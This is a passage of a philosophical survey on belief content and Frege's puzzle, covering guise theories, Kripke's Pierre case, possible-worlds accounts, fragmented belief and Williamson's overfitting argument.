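The Fregean test carries a milder version of this risk. If we count two contents wherever a rational person could take different attitudes to two sentences, it follows trivially that rational people never take different attitudes to one content. To criticise someone for treating equivalent descriptions differently, we need a way of counting contents that doesn't depend on whether her attitudes are reasonable. Topics provide one, but they imply that some careful people are inconsistent. A person who accepts the sentence about Ann and doubts the sentence about Cy has two attitudes toward one content, and only the limits of her reasoning can excuse her.

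## Guise theories: one content believed in different ways

Guise theorists think that Anna, too, has two attitudes toward one content. Because Orwell and Blair are the same man, they hold that "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is a writer" have the same content. Anna accepts it under one guise and rejects it under another. Guise theorists take the way the man is presented to her to be part of how she believes the content, whereas Frege took it to be part of the content itself.

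One reason to want a single content is that people who think of a thing differently can still agree about it. Suppose Bill says "I am happy" and Carla believes him. Carla seems to believe what Bill said, but he was thinking of himself in the first person, and she can't think of him that way. If the way of thinking were part of the content, it would be hard to say what they agree about. A Fregean can answer that their two senses are similar enough, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it will probably be hard to find a standard of similarity looser than sameness of sense and stricter than sameness of reference.

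Guise theories rely on a distinction that the philosopher John Perry drew in the 1970s between what a person believes and the state she is in when she believes it. When Bill and Carla each think "I am hungry", they are in the same kind of state, and each will look for food, but Bill's belief is about Bill and Carla's is about Carla. If Carla points at Bill and thinks "He is hungry", she believes what Bill believes but is in a different state.

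### Salmon's three-place relation

Nathan Salmon gave the best-known guise theory in *Frege's Puzzle* (1986). He defends Millianism, the view that a name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence. In the Superman story, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" therefore have the same content, made up of one man and the property of flying.

Belief looks like a relation between two things, a believer and a content. Salmon analyses it in terms of a relation between three. Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn’t He?*, now with an accent on his name, restates the analysis: *x* believes *p* if and only if

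∃*g* [*x* grasps *p* by means of *g* & BEL(*x*, *p*, *g*)]

In words, there is at least one guise *g* under which *x* grasps the content *p* and inwardly assents to it. Lois Lane, for example, works with Clark and does not know that he is Superman.

1. Lois grasps the content of "Superman flies" by means of a guise that she connects with the man in the cape, and she assents to it.
2. "Clark Kent flies" has the same content.
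3. So there is a guise by means of which Lois grasps the content of "Clark Kent flies" and assents to it.
4. So Lois believes that Clark Kent flies.

Lois would laugh at the sentence "Clark Kent flies", but that only shows that there is another guise under which she does not assent. The formula separates two things that we might mean by saying that she doesn't believe it:

- **Not believing *p*:** ¬∃*g* [Lois grasps *p* by means of *g* & BEL(Lois, *p*, *g*)]
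- **Withholding belief from *p*:** ∃*g* [Lois grasps *p* by means of *g* & ¬BEL(Lois, *p*, *g*)]

Lois withholds belief, but she does believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares inferring that she doesn't believe from the fact that she withholds belief to inferring that Sally didn't walk to school from the fact that she didn't walk there naked.

Salmon must therefore accept that Anna believes that Blair is a writer. He must also accept that she knows that Orwell is Blair, the conclusion that made the substitution rule look absurd. Sider (1995), in *Three Problems for Richard's Theory of Belief Ascription*, describes Salmon and Scott Soames as accepting the same kind of conclusion about Lois, that strictly speaking she knows that Clark Kent is Superman.

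Salmon argues that reports like "Lois believes that Clark Kent flies" sound wrong because they are misleading, even though they are true. If John is always sober, "John is sober today" is true, but it suggests that on other days he isn't. The report about Lois likewise suggests that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent flies". That suggestion is false, so we mistakenly think the report is false too.

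The comparison isn't very close. A hearer who knows John can recognise that the remark is literally true and then ask why anyone would make it. H. P. Grice, who worked out the standard theory of such suggestions, thought that a hearer must be able to reconstruct them in this way. But hardly anyone starts from the thought that Lois literally believes that Clark flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to solve this problem by suggesting that ordinary speakers do not clearly separate what a person believes from how she believes it, so they use reports to convey both without noticing that the words express only what she believes. David Braun agrees with Salmon about which reports are true but doubts that speakers convey anything about ways of believing. He thinks the different suggestions of the simple sentences "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are enough to explain our judgements.

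Negative reports are even harder for Salmon's theory to accommodate. On his theory, "Lois doesn't believe that Clark Kent flies" is false, though nearly everyone who knows the story would assert it. Gary Ostertag's *A Puzzle About Disbelief* (2005) argues that pragmatics can't explain this case, according to the abstract reproduced on The Logic Museum.

Comparisons raise another problem. Lois believes that Superman is stronger than Clark Kent, so on Salmon's theory she believes that Superman is stronger than Superman. Salmon and Thomas McKay deny that she therefore believes that he is stronger than himself, which no sensible person believes of anyone. They argue that being stronger than Superman and being stronger than oneself are different properties, so the contents differ even though both concern the same man. But "Lois believes that Superman is stronger than Superman" is still true on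 the theory, and few people will find that easy to accept.

### Reports that refer to ways of thinking

In 1989, Mark Crimmins and Perry tried to keep the single content without contradicting what everybody says about Lois. They proposed that someone who reports a belief tacitly refers to the way the believer thinks of the object. Perry's model for tacit reference is "It is raining", which doesn't mention a place although the speaker means that it is raining in a particular place. On this account, "Lois believes that Superman flies" is true because she believes the content by way of her Superman notion, and "Lois believes that Clark Kent flies" is false because she doesn't believe the same content by way of her Clark notion. The choice of name affects which notion the speaker refers to, but not the content.

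Some philosophers object that nothing in the grammar of the sentence stands for a notion. They fear that if speakers can say things that correspond to no part of the sentence, we lose the distinction between what a sentence expresses and what a speaker communicates with it. For example, a person might, in the right setting, use "2 + 2 = 4" to let a friend know that she is going to the shop, but the sentence doesn't express that.

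Mark Richard devised a case that raises a different problem for the account. Sally is talking to Bill on the telephone when she sees from her window a steamroller heading for an occupied phone booth. The man in it is Bill, but she doesn't realise this. She waves frantically at him and says nothing into the telephone. Bill tells her that a woman is waving at him and believes that he is in danger. Sally has no reason to doubt him, so she can truly say into the telephone, "The woman waving at you believes that you are in danger." Although she is that woman, she would reject "I believe that you are in danger".

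The two reports have the same words after "believes", so the difference must come from how Sally describes the believer, where exchanging expressions for the same person should not affect whether the report is true. Salmon can say that both reports are true and that the second only sounds false. Crimmins and Perry say that "I believe that you are in danger" refers to the notion that Sally herself connects with "you", and they accept that exchange fails here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that similar cases arise without the word "I" if the speaker is confused about whose beliefs she is reporting. Crimmins and Perry would then have to accept such failures in many more cases.

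Their dispute with Salmon is about language. They agree with him that Lois has one content before her and two ways of taking it.

Hector-Neri Castañeda, who developed Guise Theory from the 1970s, used the word "guise" differently from Salmon. Salmon's guises stand between a believer and a content, whereas Castañeda thought that ordinary objects consist of guises. On his view, Blair is a system of guises that includes the author of *The Road to Wigan Pier* and the shopkeeper who sells Anna her bacon. Castañeda called the relation that joins these guises consubstantiation, and it is weaker than strict identity. Anna's belief and her denial then concern different guises, so they have different contents. This makes Castañeda's theory closer to Frege's than to Salmon's.

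### Pierre and Paderewski

Kripke argued in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) that Anna's case doesn't show that exchanging names can make a true report false, because equally absurd results follow when we don't exchange any names. If the case did show this, it would refute Salmon's theory.

Pierre grew up in France and speaks only French. He has heard wonderful things about a distant city called Londres, and he says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an ugly district of London. His neighbours speak no French, so he picks up English from them as a child would, without translating. He learns to call the city "London", dislikes what he sees of it, and says, "London is not pretty." He still says "Londres est jolie", because he assumes that Londres is a different, prettier city.

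We can report his beliefs using only Disquotation, in French and in English, and the translation principle that if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, its translation into another language also expresses a truth.

1. Pierre sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie". By Disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
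3. Pierre sincerely accepts "London is not pretty". By Disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

Kripke considers four ways to respond. The first is to deny that Pierre still believes that London is pretty, but he believed it before he left France, if any Frenchman ever did, and he has not changed his mind. The second is to deny that he believes that London is not pretty, but he uses English as his neighbours do, and we would ascribe the belief to them. If an electric shock wiped out his French and his memories of France, he would be exactly like them, and a shock that destroys memories surely can't give him a new belief. The third is to deny both beliefs, which faces both difficulties.

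The remaining option is to say that Pierre has both beliefs and contradicts himself. But he may be a leading logician, who would never let a contradiction pass. Kripke says that Pierre "lacks information, not logical acumen".

A variant of the story shows more clearly why logic can't help him. Suppose that in France Pierre said only that if New York is pretty, then Londres is too, and that in England he says London is not pretty. We would then report that he believes both premises of a simple argument that New York is not pretty. But it would be a fallacy for him to draw that conclusion as long as he thinks Londres and London may be two cities. He needs the further premise that they are the same city, which he can't get by reasoning.

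We also contradict ourselves if we add the converse of Disquotation. Pierre does not accept "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty, but we have already reported that he does.

Kripke shows that the puzzle would arise even if Pierre associated the same descriptions with "Londres" and "London", rather than charming ones with the first and dismal ones with the second. Pierre might know each city only as the capital of its country and the site of the Queen's palace. He would say in French that Londres is the capital of Angleterre and contains le Palais de Buckingham, and in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. He could still take them for two cities if he also took England and Angleterre for two countries and thought there were two palaces.

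Banning the translation of "Londres" as "London" doesn't help either. We would then have to report Pierre's belief in a mixture of English and French, and we might have to do the same with "lapin" and "rabbit", since someone who learned the words from different examples might take them for names of different species. In any case, Kripke has a version of the puzzle in a single language. Peter has heard of a pianist called Paderewski and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. This is the same man, but Peter has a low opinion of politicians' musical gifts, so he assumes that it is someone else and denies that Paderewski had musical talent. The Brains Blog's *Let’s Talk About Paderewski* remarks that the mistake is easy to make because few people are famous as both pianists and statesmen. This version of the puzzle needs only Disquotation,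 unless we count taking Peter's English words into our own English as a kind of translation.

Kripke compares the usual argument against exchanging names with a proof in topology that relies on a faulty axiom of set theory. If the axiom leads to contradictions by itself, the topologist can't blame the hypothesis she was trying to refute. Kripke doesn't claim to know how to solve the puzzle. He also warns that we can't solve it by describing Pierre's situation in other terms, for instance by saying that Pierre thinks well of the city he calls "Londres". We still wouldn't have said whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

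Salmon does answer that question in *A Note on Kripke’s Puzzle about Belief*. Pierre believes that London is pretty, and he also believes that it is not. Contradicting oneself is usually a serious failure, but Pierre's circumstances excuse it completely. Salmon argues that Disquotation is true almost by definition. A normal speaker takes a common sentence to express what it does, and to assent sincerely is to assent because one believes what one takes the sentence to express. So a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. The converse doesn't follow, and Salmon rejects it, so he avoids the contradiction in our own reports of Pierre's beliefs.

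This argument will not persuade everyone. If we define sincere assent as assent that comes from believing the content, anyone who denies that Pierre believes that London is pretty can also deny that he sincerely assents. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* maintains that we have no principled reason to ascribe either belief to him. Goldstein, in *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, concludes that Pierre and the rest of us should form beliefs more carefully. That is probably good advice, but it doesn't solve the puzzle, because Pierre could read every French book about Londres and walk down every street in London before forming an opinion of either, and still never learn that they are the same city.

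### Do guises explain what people do?

Suppose that Lois needs heavy boxes moved and sees Clark standing idle. She believes that Superman is strong, so on Salmon's theory she believes that Clark is strong, but she doesn't ask him to help. Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, raises this kind of objection with a case about grief. Fred reads in the morning paper that Mark Twain has died. He admired Twain's books, but the news hardly affects him. Later the grocer tells him that his eccentric neighbour Sam Clemens has died, and Fred, who doesn't realise that Clemens was Twain, is very upset. We would naturally say that he is upset because he has just come to believe that Clemens is dead. But if belief were simply a relation to a content about the man, Fred would have believed this since he read the paper.

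Heck adapts a reply from Braun, on which Fred came to believe, when the grocer spoke, that his eccentric neighbour had died. This is a different content, because a description contributes more to a content than the man it fits. That leaves the question of why Fred believed it only then. He had known all along that Clemens was his neighbour, so if he had also believed since the morning that Clemens was dead, he already had both premises for this conclusion. The obvious explanation is that he had not yet learned that Clemens was dead, but the reply was supposed to replace that explanation.

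A suggestion adapted from Soames is no better. On this view, Fred had two separate beliefs in the morning, that Clemens was dead and that Clemens was his neighbour, and he later acquired the single belief that Clemens was both. This doesn't explain why he couldn't combine them earlier, since he wasn't distracted and could have held both thoughts in mind at once.

The three-place theory can explain Fred's grief. When the grocer speaks, Fred comes to assent to an old content under a new guise, the one under which he also believes that Clemens is his neighbour. He can then combine the two beliefs. Fred's grief is therefore a good argument against the simple two-place view of belief, but as Heck notes, most philosophers who share Braun's view of reports already hold the three-place view.

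Heck still finds their position close to incoherent. On their account of language, it is false that Fred "then came to believe that Sam Clemens had died", and a false statement can't follow "because" in a true explanation. Braun replies that we can explain the change with sentences that mention ways of believing, but Heck doubts that even philosophers know how to mention them. An ordinary speaker might say, "He knew that Twain was dead, but he didn't realise that it was Sam." But "didn't realise" introduces another attitude report, which Salmon must also count as strictly false. The objection is therefore good against Salmon's account of what we say, though it doesn't affect his account of what happens in Fred's mind. Crimmins and Perry can accept the everyday explanation as it stands, because on their view it refers to the way in which Fred came to believe.

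### Beliefs about beliefs

Stephen Schiffer's objection concerns people who know that Superman is Clark Kent. Most readers of Superman comics believe that Lois believes that Superman flies. They also believe that Lois does not believe that Clark Kent flies. If names contribute only their bearers, these readers believe a content and its negation. Lois can do that without being irrational, because she doesn't realise that her two ways of thinking of Superman are ways of thinking of one man. The readers do realise this, and they aren't confused about who Lois is either. So the theory seems to imply that they are irrational, which is implausible because they have only understood the story.

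Salmon (1989) replies in *Illogical Belief* that Schiffer has looked for the confusion in the wrong place, because a person can fail to recognise a content as well as a man. The readers take "that Superman flies" and "that Clark Kent flies" to stand for different things that Lois might believe. On Salmon's theory, both stand for a single content, which the readers have met under two guises and mistaken for two contents. Knowing that Superman is Clark is not enough to correct the mistake, since they would also need to accept a controversial theory of names.

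The reply is consistent, but it has the odd result that reading Salmon can remove a person's excuse for believing that Lois does not believe that Clark flies. Anyone who accepts Salmon's theory must give up that belief, as Salmon has. The reply also implies that almost everyone who has ever discussed the case has a false belief about it. That is a considerable drawback for a theory of reports, and Crimmins and Perry's account avoids it.

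### What counts as a guise

This leaves open what a guise is. In his later work, Perry distinguished belief states by their role in a person's thinking: what causes them, what she infers from them and what they lead her to do. If guises are roles of this kind, Pierre's two guises differ because one is shaped by what he hears in French and the other by what he sees in his street. A guise can't be a word, because Peter uses one name for Paderewski and still takes him for two men. It can't be a set of identifying descriptions either, since Pierre might associate the same ones with "Londres" and "London".

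Heck asks why we shouldn't count the guise as part of the content. We could, and the result would be close to a Fregean thought, but we would again have to explain what Bill and Carla agree about. We would also change what invariance requires, since invariance means having the same attitude toward the same content. Anna would then have attitudes toward two contents and would not be an exception to the principle. If contents don't include guises, she is an exception, and we have to restrict the principle.

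The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the restriction for contradictory beliefs: a person is irrational if she believes a content and its negation in the same way at the same time. The negation is a different content with its own guises, so "in the same way" must mean that the two guises correspond, as they do when Anna would express one by adding "not" to the sentence she uses for the other. A rational person therefore can't both accept and reject that Orwell is a writer while thinking of him throughout as the author she has read, but she can accept it under that guise and reject it while thinking of him as the shopkeeper. So we can demand that her attitude stay the same under a single guise, but not across guises.

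The restriction doesn't excuse Ben. He knows that Orwell is Blair, but he may still have two guises for the man, one from the bookshop and one from the bacon counter. If he accepted that Orwell is a writer and denied that Blair is, he would be at fault, because he also accepts that they are the same man and can tell by logic alone that those three beliefs can't all be true. Similarly, anyone who understands both "The cup is left of the plate" and "The plate is right of the cup" already has what she needs to connect them, even if they present the content in two ways.

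A more serious worry is that a theorist could use guises to explain away any inconsistency. Suppose a man accepts "The shop opens at nine" and, a minute later, rejects the same sentence in capital letters. A guise theorist could say that he accepts the content under a lower-case guise and rejects it under an upper-case one. If we may introduce a new guise whenever two answers conflict, nobody is ever inconsistent, and the restricted principle never applies.

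To prevent this, we should require evidence of a guise apart from the conflict it is supposed to excuse. A guise must be stable and recur in the believer's thinking. Anna's two guises pass easily, because she has added to each over the months, she looks out for Orwell's next book, and she takes complaints about bacon to the shopkeeper. The best test is which beliefs a person can combine without a further premise. Pierre can conclude that some city is both pretty and old if he learns both things about Londres in French, but not if he learns one in French and the other in English. The man with the shop sign shows no such pattern. If he reads in capitals that the shop sells bread, he will take his shopping list to the same shop.

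A guise can be brief, as long as it connects more than one belief. Heck describes looking out of a study window at a cat that resembled Heck's indoor cat, Joe, and realising after a minute or two that it was Joe. The guise under which Heck first thought of "that creature" was soon gone. But while it lasted, Heck could use it to take in new observations, connect them with one another and ask whether this was Joe. If a guise explains a single answer but plays no other part in the person's thinking, we have no reason to think that it exists.

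## Possible-worlds accounts: one content and a divided believer

Guise theorists hold that there is one content where Anna thinks there are two, but most of them still distinguish the content of "2 + 2 = 4" from that of "Equilateral triangles are equiangular", because only the second has triangles among its parts. On the possible-worlds theory, a content is just a set of worlds, and even these two sentences have the same content. The theory therefore implies that nobody can believe what one sentence expresses without believing what the other expresses.

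Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker’s theory of belief ascriptions*, derives a startling consequence in a few steps:

1. Suppose that Q is a necessary consequence of P. Then "P" and "P and Q" are true in the same worlds.
2. So anyone who believes P also believes P and Q.
3. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes both halves of it.
4. So anyone who believes P believes Q.

This is how the theory makes everyone a believer in Fermat's Last Theorem, which is a necessary consequence of anything whatever.

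### Belief as a map

Robert Stalnaker, the view's main defender, accepts this because of what he takes belief to be. In *Inquiry* (1984) he describes it as a state that, under good conditions, varies with the facts around the believer. Together with her desires, it also leads her to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if her beliefs were true. A woman who wants to get home and believes that the last bus has gone starts walking, which gets her home in the worlds where the bus has gone. Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. On Stalnaker's view, such a map only rules out some ways the world might be and leaves others open.

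Suppose that P and Q are true in exactly the same worlds. A person's state then can't vary with whether P is true without also varying with whether Q is true. Any action that would get her what she wants in all the P-worlds would also do so in all the Q-worlds. So neither part of the role distinguishes the belief that P from the belief that Q. The role doesn't depend on sentences either, which is why Stalnaker can allow that dogs and infants have beliefs.

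One might doubt that causes are this coarse. If two animals learn to pick out triangular leaves, one by the corners and the other by the sides, they seem to respond to different facts. Stalnaker can answer that they get the same information about the leaf by different mechanisms. That answer is reasonable for leaves, but he still needs another explanation for cases where a person seems to believe one of two equivalent claims and not the other, and he offers two.

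### Not knowing what a sentence expresses

His first explanation is metalinguistic, meaning it concerns language itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes P, the proposition a sentence expresses, from P*, the proposition that the sentence expresses P. A competent person can be ignorant of P* even if P is a necessary truth.

This works well for Anna. She leaves open worlds in which "Orwell" and "Blair" name two different men, and in those worlds the sentence "Orwell is Blair" expresses something false. When somebody tells her about the pen name, she rules those worlds out, so she learns a contingent fact even though the identity is necessary. She also doesn't need to have contradictory beliefs. When she says "Blair is not a writer", she believes roughly that the man called Blair who sells her bacon is not a writer, which is false but true in some possible worlds.

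Stalnaker extends the explanation to mathematics. On his view, someone who doubts a theorem fails to realise that the sentence stating it expresses the content true in every world, which is an understandable mistake because the sentence may be complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this misdescribes a mathematician who wonders about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. She knows what "even", "sum" and "prime" mean and how the grammar puts them together, so her doubt seems to be about numbers.

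Stalnaker could reply that someone can know what an expression means either by knowing how to work out what it stands for or by already knowing what it stands for. A pupil understands "37 × 43" in the first way before she works out that it stands for 1,591. Likewise, the mathematician has a procedure for determining in which worlds Goldbach's sentence is true but hasn't managed to carry it out.

This is a fair distinction, but a possible-worlds theory of belief has no room for it. Facts about what words mean are ordinary contingent facts, which a set of worlds can represent, and the mathematician knows the relevant ones. We can even describe her mathematical knowledge as knowledge about sentences:

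1. She knows that each axiom, as written, is a true sentence.
2. She knows of each simple rule, such as the one that takes us from "A" and "If A, then B" to "B", that it never leads from true sentences to a false one.
3. In every world where all this holds, every sentence that the rules let us derive from the axioms is true.
4. So each of those sentences is true in every world that her knowledge leaves open, and she knows that it is true.

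She therefore knows that every provable sentence is true without having proved any. She could be ignorant of a theorem only if she were ignorant of an axiom or one of the simple rules. Yet a student who fails to find a proof may know every rule it uses and readily apply each one when shown the step. The metalinguistic explanation was supposed to treat ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of language, but this student is not ignorant of any of the language involved.

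Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, defends the metalinguistic explanation but regards this excess of knowledge as its most pressing problem. To solve it, Soysal combines the explanation with a computational model of knowledge and belief. This restores the difference between recipe and result, but it also makes belief more than a set of worlds. The metalinguistic explanation also deals awkwardly with speakers of different languages. A Chinese-speaking and an English-speaking mathematician who wonder about Goldbach's conjecture seem to wonder about the same thing, but on this account each wonders about a different sentence.

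### Fragmented belief

Stalnaker's other explanation is that a person may have several belief states at once. The standard example comes from David Lewis's "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). Lewis once believed that the train tracks in Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

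*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) adds behaviour to the story. If you ask Lewis on Nassau Street which way is north, he points at right angles to the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the tracks. But when he wants to get from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on, as one would if the two were parallel.

No single set of worlds can represent Lewis's beliefs, because there is no world in which all three are true. The set would be empty, and every proposition is trivially true throughout an empty set, so Lewis would have believed, for example, that Princeton is in France. He didn't believe that, and he generally found his way around. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each with its own non-empty set of worlds, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. In one fragment the street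 and the tracks have their compass directions, and in another they are parallel.

Fragments can also differ without contradicting each other. Egan retells a friend's story of watching a film during a thunderstorm. When the power fails and the television goes dark, the friend goes upstairs to check email on the computer, then feels foolish when it doesn't start. Someone who had just learned that computers need electricity would have no reason to feel foolish. The friend knew it all along but didn't use that knowledge when deciding to go upstairs.

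Inconsistent beliefs are hard to demonstrate in an experiment, because a participant may change her mind between questions. Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, ran two preregistered experiments with 500 and 274 participants, using sets of questions designed to make the relevant beliefs easier or harder to access. They found inconsistent beliefs that individual participants held at the same time. As the title suggests, a person might say that whales are mammals, that mammals have hair, and that whales have no hair. This supports Lewis's claim that ordinary people have inconsistent beliefs, but separate compartments are only one possible explanation. The beliefs might all be in one store but be hard to retrieve together.

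### The same information under two prompts

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare memory to a telephone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed entries by number. These books contained the same information as ordinary ones, but a hacker who had a number and needed a name could use only a reverse book.

Their character Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in flat 23-H. If you ask him how he knows her, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H. But if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he struggles and can't answer.

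We can check that both questions call for the same content by considering a smaller building with three flats and three tenants, Ogden, Pike and Quinn, one in each flat. The tenants can be arranged in six ways, and we can treat each arrangement as a world.

| World | 23-F | 23-G | 23-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pike | Quinn | Ogden |
| 2 | Quinn | Pike | Ogden |
| 3 | Ogden | Quinn | Pike |
| 4 | Quinn | Ogden | Pike |
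| 5 | Ogden | Pike | Quinn |
| 6 | Pike | Ogden | Quinn |

"Where does Ogden live?" divides the worlds into {1, 2}, {3, 5} and {4, 6}. "Who lives in 23-H?" divides them into {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The divisions differ, but the correct answer to both questions is {1, 2}. Jack could answer both if his belief state were {1, 2}, and neither if it left all six worlds open. He can answer only the first, so we need two entries, {1, 2} for when he starts from the name and all six worlds for when he starts from the flat. Elga and Rayo call such a list an access table. Each row pairs a type of choice situation with the information the person can use in it.

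They argue that any adequate account of Jack must make his information relative to something. If we say that he has only a memory of where Ogden lives, which becomes a belief when he recalls it, we still have to specify which memories he can recall under which conditions, and that is an access table again. They think the same of guises, because we can treat a content under a guise as a content paired with a condition for accessing it. If so, part of the disagreement between Salmon and Stalnaker is about where to put the index. The two still disagree about contents, since Salmon has one content for arithmetic and another for triangles.

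Seth Yalcin and Daniel Hoek make the index a question. Yalcin treats a question as a division of the possible worlds, like the two above, and holds that a person believes something only relative to a question. Hoek connects this with action: a belief guides a choice when it answers the question that the choice raises. This helps with one of Stalnaker's examples. In 1700 William III believed that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but it would be odd to say that he believed that. On the question-relative account, he had no view because the question of nuclear war never arose for him. Berto gets a similar result by adding a topic to the content, whereas Yalcin and Hoek place the question in the believer's state and keep the content as a set of worlds.

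Questions don't seem to cover every case. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with a visual disorder who can't turn a card to match the angle of a slot when asked, but immediately turns it the right way when asked to put it into the slot. Both tasks depend on the same question of what angle the slot is at. To separate the tasks, we have to mention what she is using the answer for.

### Do fragments explain enough?

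Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks that talk of fragments only redescribes what we wanted to understand. In his version of Lewis's example, a man called Magellan sometimes acts as if two streets were parallel and sometimes as if one ran north–south and the other east–west. According to the fragmentationist, Magellan acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. But if "active" just means guiding what he does, the principle is only that he acts on a belief whenever he acts on it. We could instead specify when people retrieve particular beliefs, but then the explanation would come from psychology and we wouldn't need fragments.

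Norby adds that psychology has no divisions that match these fragments. You might be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives you the letters "Sal". A picture of an octopus may bring back what you know about octopuses but leave your beliefs about spiders dormant, even though the same memory system stores both. Each memory has its own set of cues, and these sets overlap, so the boundaries between fragments would have to fall within every real subsystem.

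Elga and Rayo say they never meant the rows of an access table to correspond to parts of the brain. They compare their tables to decision theory, which assigns people credences without specifying how the brain stores them. On their view, a table is explanatory if a few broad rows capture many of a person's dispositions. Jack's table meets this standard. From his answers to two questions, we can predict that he will redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but won't be able to call her name through the door of 23-H. Either prediction could turn out false, so the table isn't trivial. The table doesn't explain why Jack's memory works better in one direction, and Norby is right that only research on memory can explain that.

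The tables also record differences that ordinary descriptions miss. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps the police artist to draw a beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. We might say that each believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, but a detective who knew only this wouldn't know what either of them would do.

Norby also objects that fragmentation ascribes beliefs too easily. Suppose you tell a friend that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. The friend knows that the tooth isn't gold, but goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. He acts as if the tooth were gold in that one setting, so if acting on a content in some circumstances were enough for believing it, he would believe that the tooth was gold. Elga and Rayo avoid this result by denying that one row of the table is enough. They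 think it is appropriate to ascribe a belief when the table predicts a sufficient portion of the dispositions that people ordinarily associate with it. The friend doesn't have enough of these dispositions, since he would give the police a different description. "Sufficient" is vague, but so is our ordinary practice when we ask whether Jack knows his neighbour's name.

Fragmentation is weaker as an account of failures in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mark Jago's objection that it is often easy to put one's premises together but hard to see what follows. Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) gives the example of a chess player who doesn't realise that his move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz calls this a problem of access, not ignorance. He doubts that impossible worlds help, because it's unclear what impossible situation the player would have in mind, such as whether it would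 be one where the opponent can't move the bishop. He finds fragmentation more promising but still a crude simplification.

The player needs both the position and the rules to choose any move, so his knowledge of them can't be in fragments that never guide him together. We could say that his knowledge of how bishops move is available for the question "Can the bishop reach that square?" but not for "Is my king safe?" That describes his lapse correctly, but the table leaves out what he lacked, which was a search through the opponent's replies. Rayo and Elga go some way towards adding it in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. In their theory, new batches of obvious logical information become available as a person's attention shifts, and she can weigh up what to attend to next. A careful student of the sentences about Ann, Bob and Cy could then connect them in small steps, without having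 known at the start that they were equivalent.

### Heuristics and overfitting

Timothy Williamson defends coarse contents differently, by questioning the judgements that make them look too coarse. He borrows the idea of overfitting from statistics. A curve with enough adjustable terms will pass through any set of points, including mismeasured ones, so a perfect fit may not be evidence for the curve. Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, quotes Williamson's advice to look for errors in the data before adding terms to the model. Williamson thinks philosophers who distinguish necessarily equivalent contents have ignored this advice.

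Williamson suspects that we judge belief reports by a rule that combines Disquotation with its converse, so that accepting a sentence and believing what it expresses always go together. Kripke's Pierre case shows that this rule leads to contradictions. Philosophers have usually tried to qualify the rule or to refine the contents of belief. Williamson suggests instead that the rule is a heuristic, a quick method that works most of the time. When we deny that somebody believes Fermat's Last Theorem because she wouldn't accept the sentence that states it, we may be applying the heuristic where it fails.

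Williamson supports his distrust with examples of explanations. "Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox" sounds right, and "Vera is a female fox because she is a vixen" sounds wrong. But swapping synonyms turns the first sentence into the second, so he holds that they express the same content. He thinks we prefer the first because it explains a less familiar word by more familiar ones. If so, similar preferences can't establish that other equivalent sentences differ in content.

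Berto replies that Williamson needs to explain away every case, whereas his opponents need only one that he can't explain away. "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are equally simple and familiar, and neither contains "because" or "believes". A competent speaker accepts both without hesitation, but still takes them to say different things because they are about different numbers. Berto also contrasts this judgement with well-known errors of reasoning. Many people think it more likely that a woman called Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, but they usually change their minds once they understand why that can't be right. It is much harder to imagine what would convince someone that a person who says "2 + 2 = 4" and then "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" has said the same thing twice.

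Berto also warns against underfitting, which means ignoring good data to keep a theory simple. To predict our judgements about any new sentence, Williamson's heuristics would need rules for combining the contributions of its words. Berto suspects that they would then amount to a theory of meaning, with all the complexity that Williamson wanted to avoid.

Berto's point about arithmetic is convincing as a claim about what sentences say. Williamson has no worked-out heuristic that would produce the judgement, and the vixen example doesn't supply one. But Berto's reply helps little with Anna, since he concedes that our judgements are shakier for "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Williamson could therefore be wrong about triangles and right that we misreport people like Anna. Even then, he would have explained only our reports, and we would still need Stalnaker's explanations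 or Salmon's guises to say why Anna treats one man as two.

### Defective belief is still belief

If contents are sets of worlds, a person who takes different attitudes toward equivalent descriptions has one of two defects. Either she doesn't know which content one of the descriptions expresses, or she has information in one part of her mind that she isn't using in another. Neither defect is necessarily her fault. Anna couldn't have known about the pen name without being told, and nobody can think of everything she knows at once.

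Neither diagnosis implies that she has no beliefs. Someone who misunderstands a sentence has a mistaken belief about what it expresses. If we call Lewis fragmented, we credit him with at least two sets of beliefs about Princeton, each coherent enough to explain where he points and which way he walks. Because these sets are inconsistent with each other, we have reason to say that he has too many beliefs.

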